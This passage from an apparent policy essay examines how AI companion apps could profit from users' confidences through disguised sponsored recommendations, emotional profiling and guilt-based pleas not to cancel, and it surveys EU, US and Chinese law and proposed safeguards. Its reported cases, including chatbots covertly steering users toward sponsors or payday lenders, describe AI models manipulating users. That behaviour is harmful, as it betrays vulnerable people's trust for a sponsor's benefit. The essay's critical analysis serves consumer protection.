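The theory also assumes that the predictions are valuable to the businesses that buy them. Zuboff (2020) writes that surveillance capitalists "sell certainty to their business customers". Economists who have measured advertising find much less certainty. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analysed 25 large advertising experiments. The typical estimate of a campaign's return had a margin of error so wide that the advertiser could hardly tell a very profitable campaign from one that lost money.

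It is hard to measure whether an ad pays for itself because people's spending varies widely, while an ad costs very little per person. Suppose a campaign costs 14 cents per person and the advertiser keeps half of each extra dollar of sales. To break even, the ad must raise average spending by 28 cents. If spending has a standard deviation of $75, an experiment would need about 1.1 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

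Some advertising also reaches people who would have bought anyway. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis report what happened when eBay stopped buying search ads in some parts of the United States. Frequent customers kept buying, since they could easily find eBay without an ad. The ads did influence new and infrequent customers, but eBay had spent most of the money on people who would have bought without them.

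Studies disagree about how much personal data raises the price of an ad. In *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (2019), Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti found that a large media company earned only about 4% more per ad when it could recognise the visitor by a cookie. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting brought in 52% less than comparable ads. Because these estimates differ so much, it would be unwise to assume that a stored emotional profile is worth either a great deal or very little.

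These findings concern ads that people see beside something else, so they do not show that paid advice from a companion would be equally weak. The chatbots in the e-book experiments changed people's choices enough for a study with a few hundred people per group to detect the effect. Even an effect that is hard to measure can be profitable or harmful, so the economists' results weaken Zuboff's claims about certainty more than her concern about influence.

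### How well can companions shape behaviour?

Companions can influence users directly in a way that earlier platforms could not. A social network can choose which posts a user sees, but a companion can answer her doubts in its own words. Writing in Jacobin, James Muldoon calls the commercial use of this influence "intimate advertising". He compares it to Amazon's practice of forecasting local demand and stocking products before customers order them. A companion would similarly anticipate what a user will want and then nudge her to buy it.

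Zuboff argues that firms shape behaviour to make their predictions come true. An AI companion operator that earns a commission on every sleep supplement has a simpler motive for doing so, because it is paid for the sale and does not need to sell predictions.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights activist, doubts that technology companies can shape behaviour nearly as well as they claim. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), he argues that Zuboff takes their sales pitches to advertisers too seriously. He writes that much of what looks like mind control is finding people who already want something, lying to them, or controlling what they can find. The last of these comes from monopoly, which he considers the greater danger.

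A companion's operator can have some of this power over a user even in a competitive market. Someone who has confided in one companion for three years cannot easily move that history to another, so she may put up with sales pitches that would make her leave a shop.

The experiments only partly support Doctorow. Detailed knowledge of people made AI only slightly more persuasive, which fits his doubts about psychological profiling. But in the e-book shop, instructing the chatbot to persuade mattered far more than the order of the books, and the chatbots rarely lied. Persuasion in conversation therefore seems more powerful than his argument implies, at least when people care little about the choice.

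Zuboff's concern does not require mind control either. She quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who said that the technology could make people do things, even if it worked on "just five percent of people". For an app with 20 million users, that would be a million people.

### What would be wrong even if the influence were weak?

Someone who reads a friend's diary to find out what to sell her wrongs her even if she buys nothing. An operator that uses an AI companion to find out what to sell a user could wrong that user in the same way. Philosophers and lawyers have explained the wrong in different terms, including manipulation, betrayal and conflict of interest.

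Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum see the wrong as manipulation. In *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), they define it as hidden influence on a person's decisions that exploits the person's weaknesses. Olof-Ors and Smit explain that the objection is more to the damage to a person's ability to make her own decisions than to the decision she makes. A user might buy a good supplement and still have been manipulated, if the companion sold it by exploiting her fear of being a bad mother.

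This explanation is weaker when the influence is weaker. If the user ignores the remark about her children, the companion has tried to manipulate her and failed. The attempt may still be wrong, but mainly because of what it would have done if it had worked. Requiring the influence to be hidden also excludes some obvious cases of manipulation. A companion that begs a user to stay, saying it exists only for her, is using guilt openly, which is a good reason to count open exploitation of weakness as manipulation too.

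Figueroa sees the wrong as a betrayal of what users expect from a relationship. He draws on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that every social setting has norms about who may receive what information, and for what purpose. A patient who tells her doctor about a miscarriage expects the doctor to use the information to treat her. If the doctor passes it to a company that sells baby clothes, the doctor has broken the norms of medicine, even if the company never contacts the patient.

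Figueroa applies this to what a company may do with a chat. People expect a hotel to monitor its booking chatbot, at least to check that guests get correct information. But if a chatbot imitates a user's dead relative, using the chats to sell her products that remind her of that relative would breach her expectations. Figueroa also argues that disguised sales pitches damage the conversation itself, because the user can no longer tell concern from selling. He concedes that each instance may do users little harm and that companies have not yet fully adopted such advertising in companions.

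Because the breach lies in how the information is used, this account applies even when nobody buys anything. Its difficulty is that expectations change. Many users already doubt that their chats are private, and if every companion made paid recommendations, people might come to expect them. Nissenbaum answers that people should judge even a common practice by whether it serves the purposes of the setting. For a companion, the test is whether users could still confide in it and trust its replies.

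The third explanation is conflict of interest, which can exist even when the advice is sound. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) that because patients cannot know a doctor's motives, they may object to a conflict without proof that money has affected a prescription.

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, defended digital assistants by comparing them to doctors, lawyers and accountants, whom people also trust with private information because they get something in return. Zuboff replies that these professionals answer to the law and to professional bodies that can punish them, while Google faces few such constraints. If an operator wants people to trust its companion as they trust a doctor, it is reasonable to ask whether the operator accepts comparable duties.

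A conflict of interest is a risk rather than a wrong in itself. Shop assistants have an interest in what they recommend, and customers allow for it. The conflict becomes serious when someone invites others to rely on their judgement and then lets a sponsor influence that judgement. An AI companion that steered its users for a sponsor would be doing this.

### Three test cases

Suppose a woman has just moved into a new flat after a separation. She tells her companion that a street lamp wakes her at four every morning. A blackout blind would solve the problem, and a company that makes good blinds pays the operator to promote them. The product is the same in each of these cases, and only the way she hears about it differs:

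- **A labelled ad.** The companion replies as it would have without a sponsor, and a labelled ad for the blind appears below the reply.
- **An unlabelled tip.** The companion recommends the company's blind without mentioning the payment. She buys it and sleeps well.
- **An agreed tip.** When she signed up, she chose a free plan on which the companion sometimes passes on paid recommendations. It now recommends the blind.

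| Case | Is it manipulation? | Does it betray her expectations? | Is there a conflict of interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ad | No, unless it exploits her distress | Possibly, since the operator used what she confided to choose it | A limited one, if ads cannot affect the replies |
| Unlabelled tip | It hides the sponsor's influence, though it may exploit no weakness | Yes | Yes, and she does not know about it |
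| Agreed tip | Not if she can tell that the tip is paid | It depends on what she understood and still remembers | Yes, but she knows about it |

The labelled ad is the easiest to defend because she can see that someone wants to sell her something, and the companion's own advice is unchanged. She might still object that the operator used a private conversation to choose the ad. That objection would be much stronger if the operator had used her account of the separation than if it had used only the words "street lamp" and "wakes me".

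A good outcome doesn't show that the unlabelled tip was acceptable. The user got a blind that works and might thank the companion for it, but the companion recommended that company because it had paid. If a company with worse blinds had paid more, she might have got one of those. Betrayal and conflict of interest explain what is wrong with the tip better than manipulation does, because the companion gave her a sound reason to buy and may not have exploited any weakness.

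Whether a paid tip she agreed to is acceptable depends on the details. A sentence in the terms of service would not tell her much, and agreement in January may mean little by June, when she has come to think of the companion as a friend. If the companion says "this is a paid recommendation" each time, she can allow for the payment. Contextual integrity adds another test, because consent is only one of the norms that govern how information should flow. She might have agreed to paid tips about household goods without expecting one when she describes a panic attack.

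Her agreement does not remove the conflict of interest either, and disclosing it may not protect her. In an experiment described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. A companion has no conscience that disclosure could ease, but its users could still correct too little for its bias.

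### The defence: relevant offers and free access

The best argument for advertising in companions is that it can benefit users. The woman with the street lamp may never have heard of blackout blinds, and an ad that tells her about them helps her. Advertising can also pay for companions for people who cannot afford a subscription, some of whom may be lonely partly because they are poor.

Zuboff cites a 2014 Pew survey in which 55% of American adults were willing to share some personal information in return for free online services, but 91% agreed that consumers had lost control of their data. Varian treats this exchange as a fair bargain, while Zuboff argues that people have little choice when they need the service to take part in ordinary life. Her objection is weaker for companions than for search engines, because most people manage without a companion. It is stronger for a user who is already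 attached and would lose the relationship by refusing new terms.

Operators do not seem to need hidden payments to offer free access. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about 3 cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and could earn five times as much with advertising like that on social media. At 15 cents an hour, someone who talked to a companion for an hour a day would bring in about $4.50 a month, less than half the price of Character.AI's paid plan. Social media companies earn money largely from ads that users can see, so an operator could try to reach this figure without having its companion disguise paid promotion.

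Relevance is also a weaker defence of paid advice than of labelled ads. If the companion would have recommended the blind anyway, the sponsor has paid for nothing. If the payment changes the recommendation, the companion is no longer recommending what it would otherwise have rated best. The exception is a good product that the companion had no information about. An operator could let companies supply information about their products while leaving the companion free to recommend something else.

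## What does the law already forbid?

Consumer law in the EU and the United States already forbids operators from passing off a sponsor's message as a companion's own advice. It does much less to stop them from using a user's feelings to decide what to sell her and when. European data protection law usually requires the user's consent for this. American laws on AI companions mostly deal with suicide, children and notices that the companion is not human. Utah has the strictest rule on using conversations for advertising, but it covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy.

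### Hidden advertising

In the EU, the main rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers anything a business does to promote or sell a product to consumers. A business breaks it by hiding a commercial purpose in a way that is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made. The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 also requires online advertising to be recognisable as advertising and to identify the company behind it. An operator whose companion recommends a sponsor's product without mentioning the payment would probably break both directives, even if the product is good.

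The 2005 directive also lists practices that are always unfair, so a regulator does not have to show that they affect anyone's decision. Two of them, undisclosed paid promotion in media articles and search results that conceal payments for a higher ranking, resemble a companion's unlabelled tip. A companion's reply is not clearly a media article or a search result. But if a user asks her companion to find a sleep aid, the operator might be providing search results, and would then have to disclose that a shop had paid for first place.

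American law reaches much the same result with a more general rule. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency has applied this to ads that look like news articles and to influencers who do not mention that a brand pays them. In *The Luring Test*, a 2023 blog post, FTC staff wrote that people should know if a generative AI answer is steering them to a product because of a commercial relationship. The post does not bind courts, but a companion that makes paid recommendations without disclosing the payment closely resembles an influencer who does the same.

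The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It can order the company to stop, and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. States have their own consumer laws, which many attorneys general can enforce with fines.

These rules mainly ensure that users know who is paying, so an operator that clearly labels its ads usually complies. In the e-book experiments, labels made no clear difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. An operator could therefore obey the law and keep most of its influence. Figueroa still sees consumer law as the right starting point, because new laws on companions can overlook advertising in conversation.

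### Pressure on people in distress

An operator can also pressure a user without hiding anything, for example by having her companion beg her not to cancel. The 2005 directive bans aggressive practices, including using a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. Regulators and courts must consider whether the business exploited a misfortune it knew about that was serious enough to impair her judgement, and a recent separation could well qualify.

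Emotional data could count against the operator in such a case. A stored note that she separated in March and lies awake at night would help show that the operator knew. It is less clear whether a company "knows" something that its software has processed but no employee has read.

The European Commission, which proposes and helps to enforce EU law, published guidance on the directive in 2021. One of its examples is a business that detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional ads accordingly. The leaked Facebook document had described something very similar in 2017. In the Commission's view, the directive can already cover ads timed to a person's mood, though the guidance is not binding.

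The American test for unfairness is harder to meet. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can count as substantial injury, but the FTC's 1980 policy statement says that emotional harm ordinarily will not. If an AI companion used guilt to get lonely users to spend money, the FTC could therefore act more easily over their financial losses than over the guilt.

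### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of manipulation outright. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an AI system to break the first ban, it must meet four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
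3. She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition involves the same comparison as Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence, so an investigator would struggle to prove it without the operator's help.

The fourth condition excludes most ordinary sales. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the Commission accepts that harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and says that companion apps could cause serious psychological harm by making users emotionally dependent. But buying a month's supply of an unnecessary supplement would hardly count. The harm might meet the threshold if a user spent her savings over a year or stopped seeing her doctor, since the Act's preamble allows for harm that builds up over time. Ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, according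 to the preamble.

A second ban covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique. The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness from this ban because anyone can be lonely, although exploiting loneliness may still break the first ban. The second ban fits poor users better than lonely ones. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, most models recommended payday lenders to a user in serious financial trouble. A product that steered real users this way could come much closer to breaking the second ban.

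The Commission is also planning a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law on matters such as addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the text, so the act imposes no duties yet.

### When is a feeling sensitive data?

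The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies both to what a user tells her companion and to what software infers about her. It has stricter rules for a list of certain kinds of data, which includes data about health, sex life and religious beliefs but not emotions. A company may generally use the listed kinds only with the person's explicit consent or under narrow exceptions.

But the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the list broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so data can be sensitive even if it reveals something only by deduction. In 2024 it held that an online order for a non-prescription medicine sold only by pharmacies is health data, even though the customer might be buying it for someone else. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the protection does not depend on whether the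 information is correct, so an operator could not escape the rules by arguing that its emotion classifier is often wrong.

Under these rulings, a label such as "shows signs of depression" is almost certainly health data, and a record of weeks of insomnia probably is too. "Sad on Sunday evening" is harder to classify, because sadness is not an illness. But if an operator stores a user's moods for a year, the pattern may point to a disorder that no single entry would reveal. The Court does not appear to have decided when data about ordinary feelings becomes health data.

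Despite this uncertainty, an operator that wants to target ads using someone's conversations will usually need her consent, which has to be explicit for health data. In the 2023 case, the Court held that without users' consent, Meta could not justify personalised ads as necessary for its contract with them or as a legitimate interest that outweighed their rights. A user can also object to direct marketing at any time, and the operator then has to stop using her data for it.

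The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends on the state:

- Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers inferences about a person's mental health, even if software derived them from data that has nothing to do with health. A company needs consent to use such data for more than the service the person requested, and a signed authorisation to sell it.
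- California lets people limit a company's use of sensitive information, including health information, and opt out of ads based on their activity with other companies. The opt-out does not cover an operator that uses its own chats to choose ads in its own app.

The FTC can also act when a company breaks its privacy promises. In 2023 it took action against BetterHelp, an online therapy company, for sharing customers' email addresses and health information with Facebook and others for advertising after promising to keep the information private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and stop sharing health data for advertising. A companion operator that did the same could face similar action. The FTC would have a harder case against an operator that had openly told users their chats would determine their ads.

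### Emotion recognition and ads on platforms

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition do not cover most of what companion operators do. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under the Commission's guidelines, analysing the content of text does not count, although analysing how someone types does. An operator can therefore run a loneliness classifier on every message without using an emotion recognition system in the legal sense. The definition may leave out the more effective method, since El-Tawil and colleagues' results suggest that when people discuss personal subjects, their words reveal more than their voices.

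If a companion analyses a user's tone of voice, the Act requires the company using the system to tell the user. It also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that offered its staff a companion for their well-being could not let it infer their moods from their voices unless an exception applied, but this ban would not stop the companion from analysing what they typed.

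The Digital Services Act, another EU law, comes closer to regulating emotional advertising. It bars online platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with sensitive data, and from showing any ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. However, the act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, such as a social network, so an app for private conversations with a companion does not obviously qualify. The rules could apply to an app on which users publish characters for others, and they clearly apply to Facebook and Instagram if Meta uses AI chats to choose ads there.

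### Laws written for companions

Lawmakers have passed many laws on companions since 2025. These are the most relevant:

| Law | In force from | Rules on advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's law on mental-health chatbots | 7 May 2025 | Requires labels and bars the use of what users say to choose ads |
| New York's Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | None |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | None |
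| China's measures on human-like AI | 15 July 2026 | No specific rules, but a ban on emotional manipulation into harmful decisions |
| California's SB 1119 | Advertising rules from 1 July 2027 | Limits targeted ads to children |

New York General Business Law's *Prohibitions and requirements* requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The same law's *Notifications* requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours.

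The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, imposes similar duties. Operators must publish their suicide protocol and tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The notices in both states disclose that the companion is artificial, but not who is paying for its advice. The EU has a similar notice duty, which starts on 2 August 2026 according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

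Other states have followed this model. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), Tobey, Carr and Atleson count twelve states with such laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force in September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The paper identifies four common themes, none of which is advertising: disclosure that the companion is AI, protection of minors, crisis protocols, and limits on posing as a licensed professional.

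Some of the new laws restrict how AI companions sell to minors. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Washington State will forbid companions from asking minors for gifts or purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, goes further. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) bars operators from using personal information from a chat to target ads at a child. They may show labelled contextual ads based on the child's age, rough location, device and "expressed interest in goods or services" during that session. For example, a teenager who asks about running shoes could see an ad for them. But showing a make-up ad to a teenager because she writes that she feels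 ugly would probably break the law, since she has expressed no interest in buying anything.

SB 1119 can also protect adults, because an operator that doesn't determine users' ages as the law prescribes must give everyone the protections meant for children, including the advertising limits. Most operators that want to sell targeted ads will presumably check ages.

Judging by its text alone, SB 1119 may leave a six-month gap in protections for children. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, in this case 1 January 2027. But SB 1119's replacement rules on breaks, purchases and advertising don't start until 1 July 2027.

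### Utah's rule on what users say

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) allows the supplier of a mental-health chatbot to advertise a specific product in a conversation only if the chatbot clearly identifies the ad and discloses any sponsorship. The supplier may not use what the user has said to decide whether to show an ad, which product or type of product to advertise, or how to present it. This rule prohibits even contextual advertising, which most privacy laws treat as the safer kind.

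As an exception, a supplier may use what a user says to decide whether to show her an ad for its own chatbot service. It could offer a subscription to someone who has just described a panic attack, but it may not tailor the ad's presentation to what she said.

The law also forbids suppliers from selling or sharing what users write, with limited exceptions for health information. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500, so a supplier that showed one unlawful ad to each of 10,000 users could face fines of up to $25 million.

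The rules apply only to chatbots whose conversations resemble a person's confidential talks with a licensed therapist. In addition, either the supplier must present the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or a reasonable person would have to believe that it can. A companion marketed as a friend or a girlfriend could easily fall outside this definition, even if its users tell it the same things they would tell a therapist.

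In 2026, Utah nearly passed a law covering AI companions in general. The bill, HB 438, would have required operators to label ads and restricted the targeting of ads at minors, according to Better Utah Institute. It passed the House 68 to 1 but, Ungovr reports, the Senate did not pass it before the session ended.

### China's ban on emotional manipulation

China's rules address manipulation most directly. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not use emotional manipulation to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. They also may not foster emotional dependence or design a service to control users psychologically. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Chinese ban does not require the harm to be significant, so inducing a user to make a pointless purchase could violate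 it, depending on how officials interpret "unreasonable".

When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep her there. Many of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on American companion apps would probably break this rule.

The measures are weaker on emotional data. Providers need a user's explicit consent to share her conversations with a third party, unless another law allows it. They also need her separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in those conversations. These rules would stop an operator from secretly sending her chats to a sponsor, but they do not specifically prevent it from analysing the chats itself and choosing products for the sponsor. A commentary from Fudan University warns of such use, in which users believe they are receiving comfort while they give a company emotional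 data for free.

Most fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), roughly what 1,500 subscribers would pay in a month at Character.AI's price. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or shut down the service, which is a much stronger deterrent. The measures exclude work assistants and question-answering services that do not provide ongoing emotional interaction, and they probably do not apply to providers outside China.

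### What regulators have done so far

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025. According to Browning, the authority found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had not clearly told them what it collected, why, or who received it. It also criticised Luka for lacking age checks and sufficient safeguards for psychological data, and ordered the company to give Italian users a new privacy policy and an easy way to exercise their rights. The case shows that existing data protection law applies to AI companions, but the authority did not accuse Luka of steering users' choices.

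In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm, especially to children, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The answers could reveal whether any of the companies use emotional data commercially. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

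In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI to the Department of Justice, alleging that the chatbot posed risks to young users. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, opposed the referral. State authorities have brought cases too. In May 2026, Rijo reports, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist. The attorneys general who objected to the sale of Character.AI's chats relied partly on the company's privacy promises. None of these cases concerned a companion that secretly promoted a sponsor's product.

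### The sleepless user and her sponsor

The recently separated woman who cannot sleep at 1 a.m. would have quite different protection depending on where she lives. The table shows the law in force in December 2026 and assumes that she is an adult. The Utah column also assumes that her companion legally counts as a mental-health chatbot.

| What the operator does | EU | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
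| Has the companion recommend the supplement without disclosing the payment | Almost certainly unlawful | Very probably deceptive | Unlawful |
| Shows a labelled ad because she wrote that she cannot sleep | Probably needs her explicit consent | Probably lawful | Unlawful |
| Shows a labelled ad at 1 a.m. because her record shows that she is usually awake then | Usually needs her consent | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
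| Has the companion blame missing nutrients without naming a product | Probably unlawful if the sponsor paid for it | Possibly deceptive | Unclear |
| Has the companion appeal to their relationship when she wants to cancel the supplement | Possibly an aggressive practice | Probably lawful if she can still cancel easily | May not tailor the appeal to what she has said, if it counts as an ad |

The secretly paid recommendation is the clearest violation everywhere, and the sponsor could be liable as well as the operator. Other rules restrict the sale itself. In the EU, companies may make only authorised health claims for supplements. In the United States, a federal law on online subscriptions requires the seller to disclose the terms of a free trial clearly, get the customer's consent before charging her, and offer a simple way to cancel.

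The AI Act's ban on manipulation would probably not help her, because a few months of unnecessary supplements are unlikely to amount to significant harm. European consumer law has a lower threshold, so it is the more useful protection.

If she lives in California, the main gap in the law is that the operator can analyse what she writes and use it to choose a labelled ad in its own app. She may be able to limit its use of her health information, but she has to know about that right and exercise it. SB 243 doesn't protect her from this kind of targeting, and SB 1119 will protect her only if her operator chooses not to check ages. She would be in much the same position in Utah if her companion counted as a friend and not as a mental-health chatbot.

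Utah's law has a narrower gap, even for mental-health chatbots. It restricts the use of "content provided" by the user, which may not cover when she opens the app or how often she follows recommendations that mention her children. An operator could argue that it may choose ads using this record of her behaviour, which she cannot easily see or control.

The remark about nutrients shows how hard these laws can be to enforce. If the sponsor paid for the remark, the operator has hidden a commercial purpose, but the user sees only a plausible explanation of her insomnia. Regulators can demand the system prompt and the sponsor's contract, but they need a reason to investigate, and she has no reason to complain. California's new law will require independent audits of large operators, with the first due by 2029, but the audits will cover children's safety, and the full reports will be confidential.

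## What oversight would keep a companion on its user's side?

A ban on paid promotion in a companion's replies would probably do the most to keep it on its user's side, because experiments suggest that paid advice influences people far more than ads placed beside it. But a ban works only if someone can detect violations, which requires repeated tests and access to the operator's records. Disclosure, a duty of loyalty, limits on emotional data and models that refuse harmful instructions would each address something a ban does not. All these measures could reduce the advertising income that helps keep companions free.

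### Disclosure

The mildest proposal is to make operators tell users when someone has paid for a recommendation. Snyder, who works for the NAI, an advertising industry body, argues in *Advertising in AI Chatbots* that users must understand what they are seeing, so a technically correct label is not enough. Snyder would apply this standard to sales commissions too, where there may be no visible ad. Practice is uneven even for ordinary ads. In May 2026, Snyder found that a Volkswagen ad in ChatGPT came with a link explaining ads and personalisation, while a Hilton ad did not.

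Labels, however, barely changed what people chose in the e-book experiments. They also leave the user to correct for the companion's bias, perhaps when she is upset. A companion could disclose the payment in its own reply, which would be harder to miss, but no published experiment appears to have tested this with users who are attached to their companions.

Disclosure may be more useful to people other than the user. If operators had to publish a register of sponsors, products and dates, few users would read it, but an auditor would know which brands to test for. Software can also act on labels. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei cite an audit in which AI shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the shopping platform endorsed. A platform could therefore get around the label by endorsing whatever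 it was paid to sell.

### A ban on promotion inside the conversation

Figueroa wants lawmakers to ban advertising within the dialogue or in the voice of the companion's persona, while still allowing labelled ads below a reply. He compares the ban to an American law that restricts companies that slip another firm's offer into the end of an online purchase, when customers think they have finished buying. He also cites the Federal Trade Commission's case against Joe Camel, a cartoon character that advertised cigarettes in a style children associate with entertainment. In both cases, people could easily fail to recognise a sales pitch because of where it appeared.

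The e-book experiments support banning persuasion by the chatbot itself, which had a large effect, while still letting operators earn money from ad placement, which had very little effect.

Critics could reply that people often want product recommendations and that nobody can say exactly when a conversation becomes relational. For example, someone may ask ChatGPT about mattresses and mention her divorce two messages later. American courts also protect truthful advertising as commercial speech, so a very broad ban might not survive a legal challenge.

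Lawmakers could avoid much of this difficulty by banning payment for recommendations rather than the recommendations themselves. A companion could then suggest any mattress, as long as nobody had paid to influence the reply. If the rule covered every reply from a service that people use as a companion, nobody would have to classify individual conversations.

The law would still need careful wording. A ban on "advertising content" might not cover a paid remark that mentions missing nutrients but names no product. A ban on outside payments would not cover Figueroa's main example, in which Replika sent a blurred picture to sell its own subscription. The law would have to cover any change an operator makes to a companion's replies in order to sell something, except for answers to questions about the operator's own prices and plans.

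Figueroa thinks consumer authorities could act before lawmakers do. The Federal Trade Commission can write rules against unfair or deceptive practices, a power he and others consider underused. He prefers consumer law to the EU's AI Act. He thinks the Act's bans on manipulation overlook how a companion's ordinary design and business model make people dependent.

### A legal duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would require operators to put the user's interests first, whereas a ban only lists what they may not do. The law already imposes such duties on fiduciaries such as doctors and lawyers, whose clients have to trust them with private information and cannot easily check their work. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that many online companies are in a similar position. He would give them narrower duties than doctors have.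 They could still show ads, but they could not use people's confidences to betray them.

Balkin's theory also offers an answer to the free-speech objection. American law can stop a lawyer from using a client's secrets against the client, even though this restricts what the lawyer may say. If operators owe users a similar duty, lawmakers may have more room to regulate what companions say to users.

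Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner applied the idea to AI in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They call an AI system loyal to the extent that its designers minimise and reveal conflicts of interest and give priority to users' interests. An operator would break such a duty if its companion begged a user not to cancel, or if a health insurer's companion talked a user out of seeing a therapist. A ban on sponsored replies would not cover either case, because neither involves an outside advertiser.

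Evidence from finance suggests that such duties can change what advisers sell. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022), Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied American brokers who sold variable annuities, a type of retirement investment. After the government moved to hold these brokers to a fiduciary standard, sales of high-fee annuities fell by 52%. A court struck down the rule in 2018. Enforcing a similar duty for companions would be harder because a companion's advice, unlike an annuity, has no stated fee.

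Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of American companies already owe duties to their shareholders, who may profit when the company exploits its users. A company that relies on targeted advertising has a constant conflict of interest, while a doctor may face one only sometimes. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would make such companies look trustworthy and weaken support for stronger measures, such as breaking them up.

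Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that duties to shareholders do not allow a company to break the law. If the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to comply, as they do with pollution limits. His reply answers the legal objection better than the economic one. An operator that depended on paid steering would still have a strong incentive to hide it or to argue that it served the user. An operator funded by subscriptions could comply more easily, so the duty might push the industry towards subscriptions.

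Courts would also find it hard to decide what loyalty requires when a user's wishes conflict with her well-being, for example if she wants to talk for five hours every night. They could leave most such choices to her and focus on cases where the operator gains from a particular choice. Lawmakers could help by shifting the burden of proof, so that an operator that took a sponsor's money had to show its advice would have been the same without it.

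### Limits on emotional data

A law against building lasting emotional profiles would keep operators from using them. Snyder proposes that chatbots choose ads from the least specific information that works, keep advertising topics only briefly, and never turn sensitive conversations into permanent targeting categories. An operator could then show an ad for a sleep app during a chat about insomnia, but it could not save "separated and sleeps badly" as a category for targeting the user later.

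*AI Companions*, by Polgar and Ferentinos, reports a non-scientific survey of 108 people by All Tech Is Human, a group concerned with technology's effects on society. Respondents said companies should collect as little data as possible by default and should not give worse service to people who refuse consent. The second demand especially matters for attached users, who might accept almost any terms to keep their companion.

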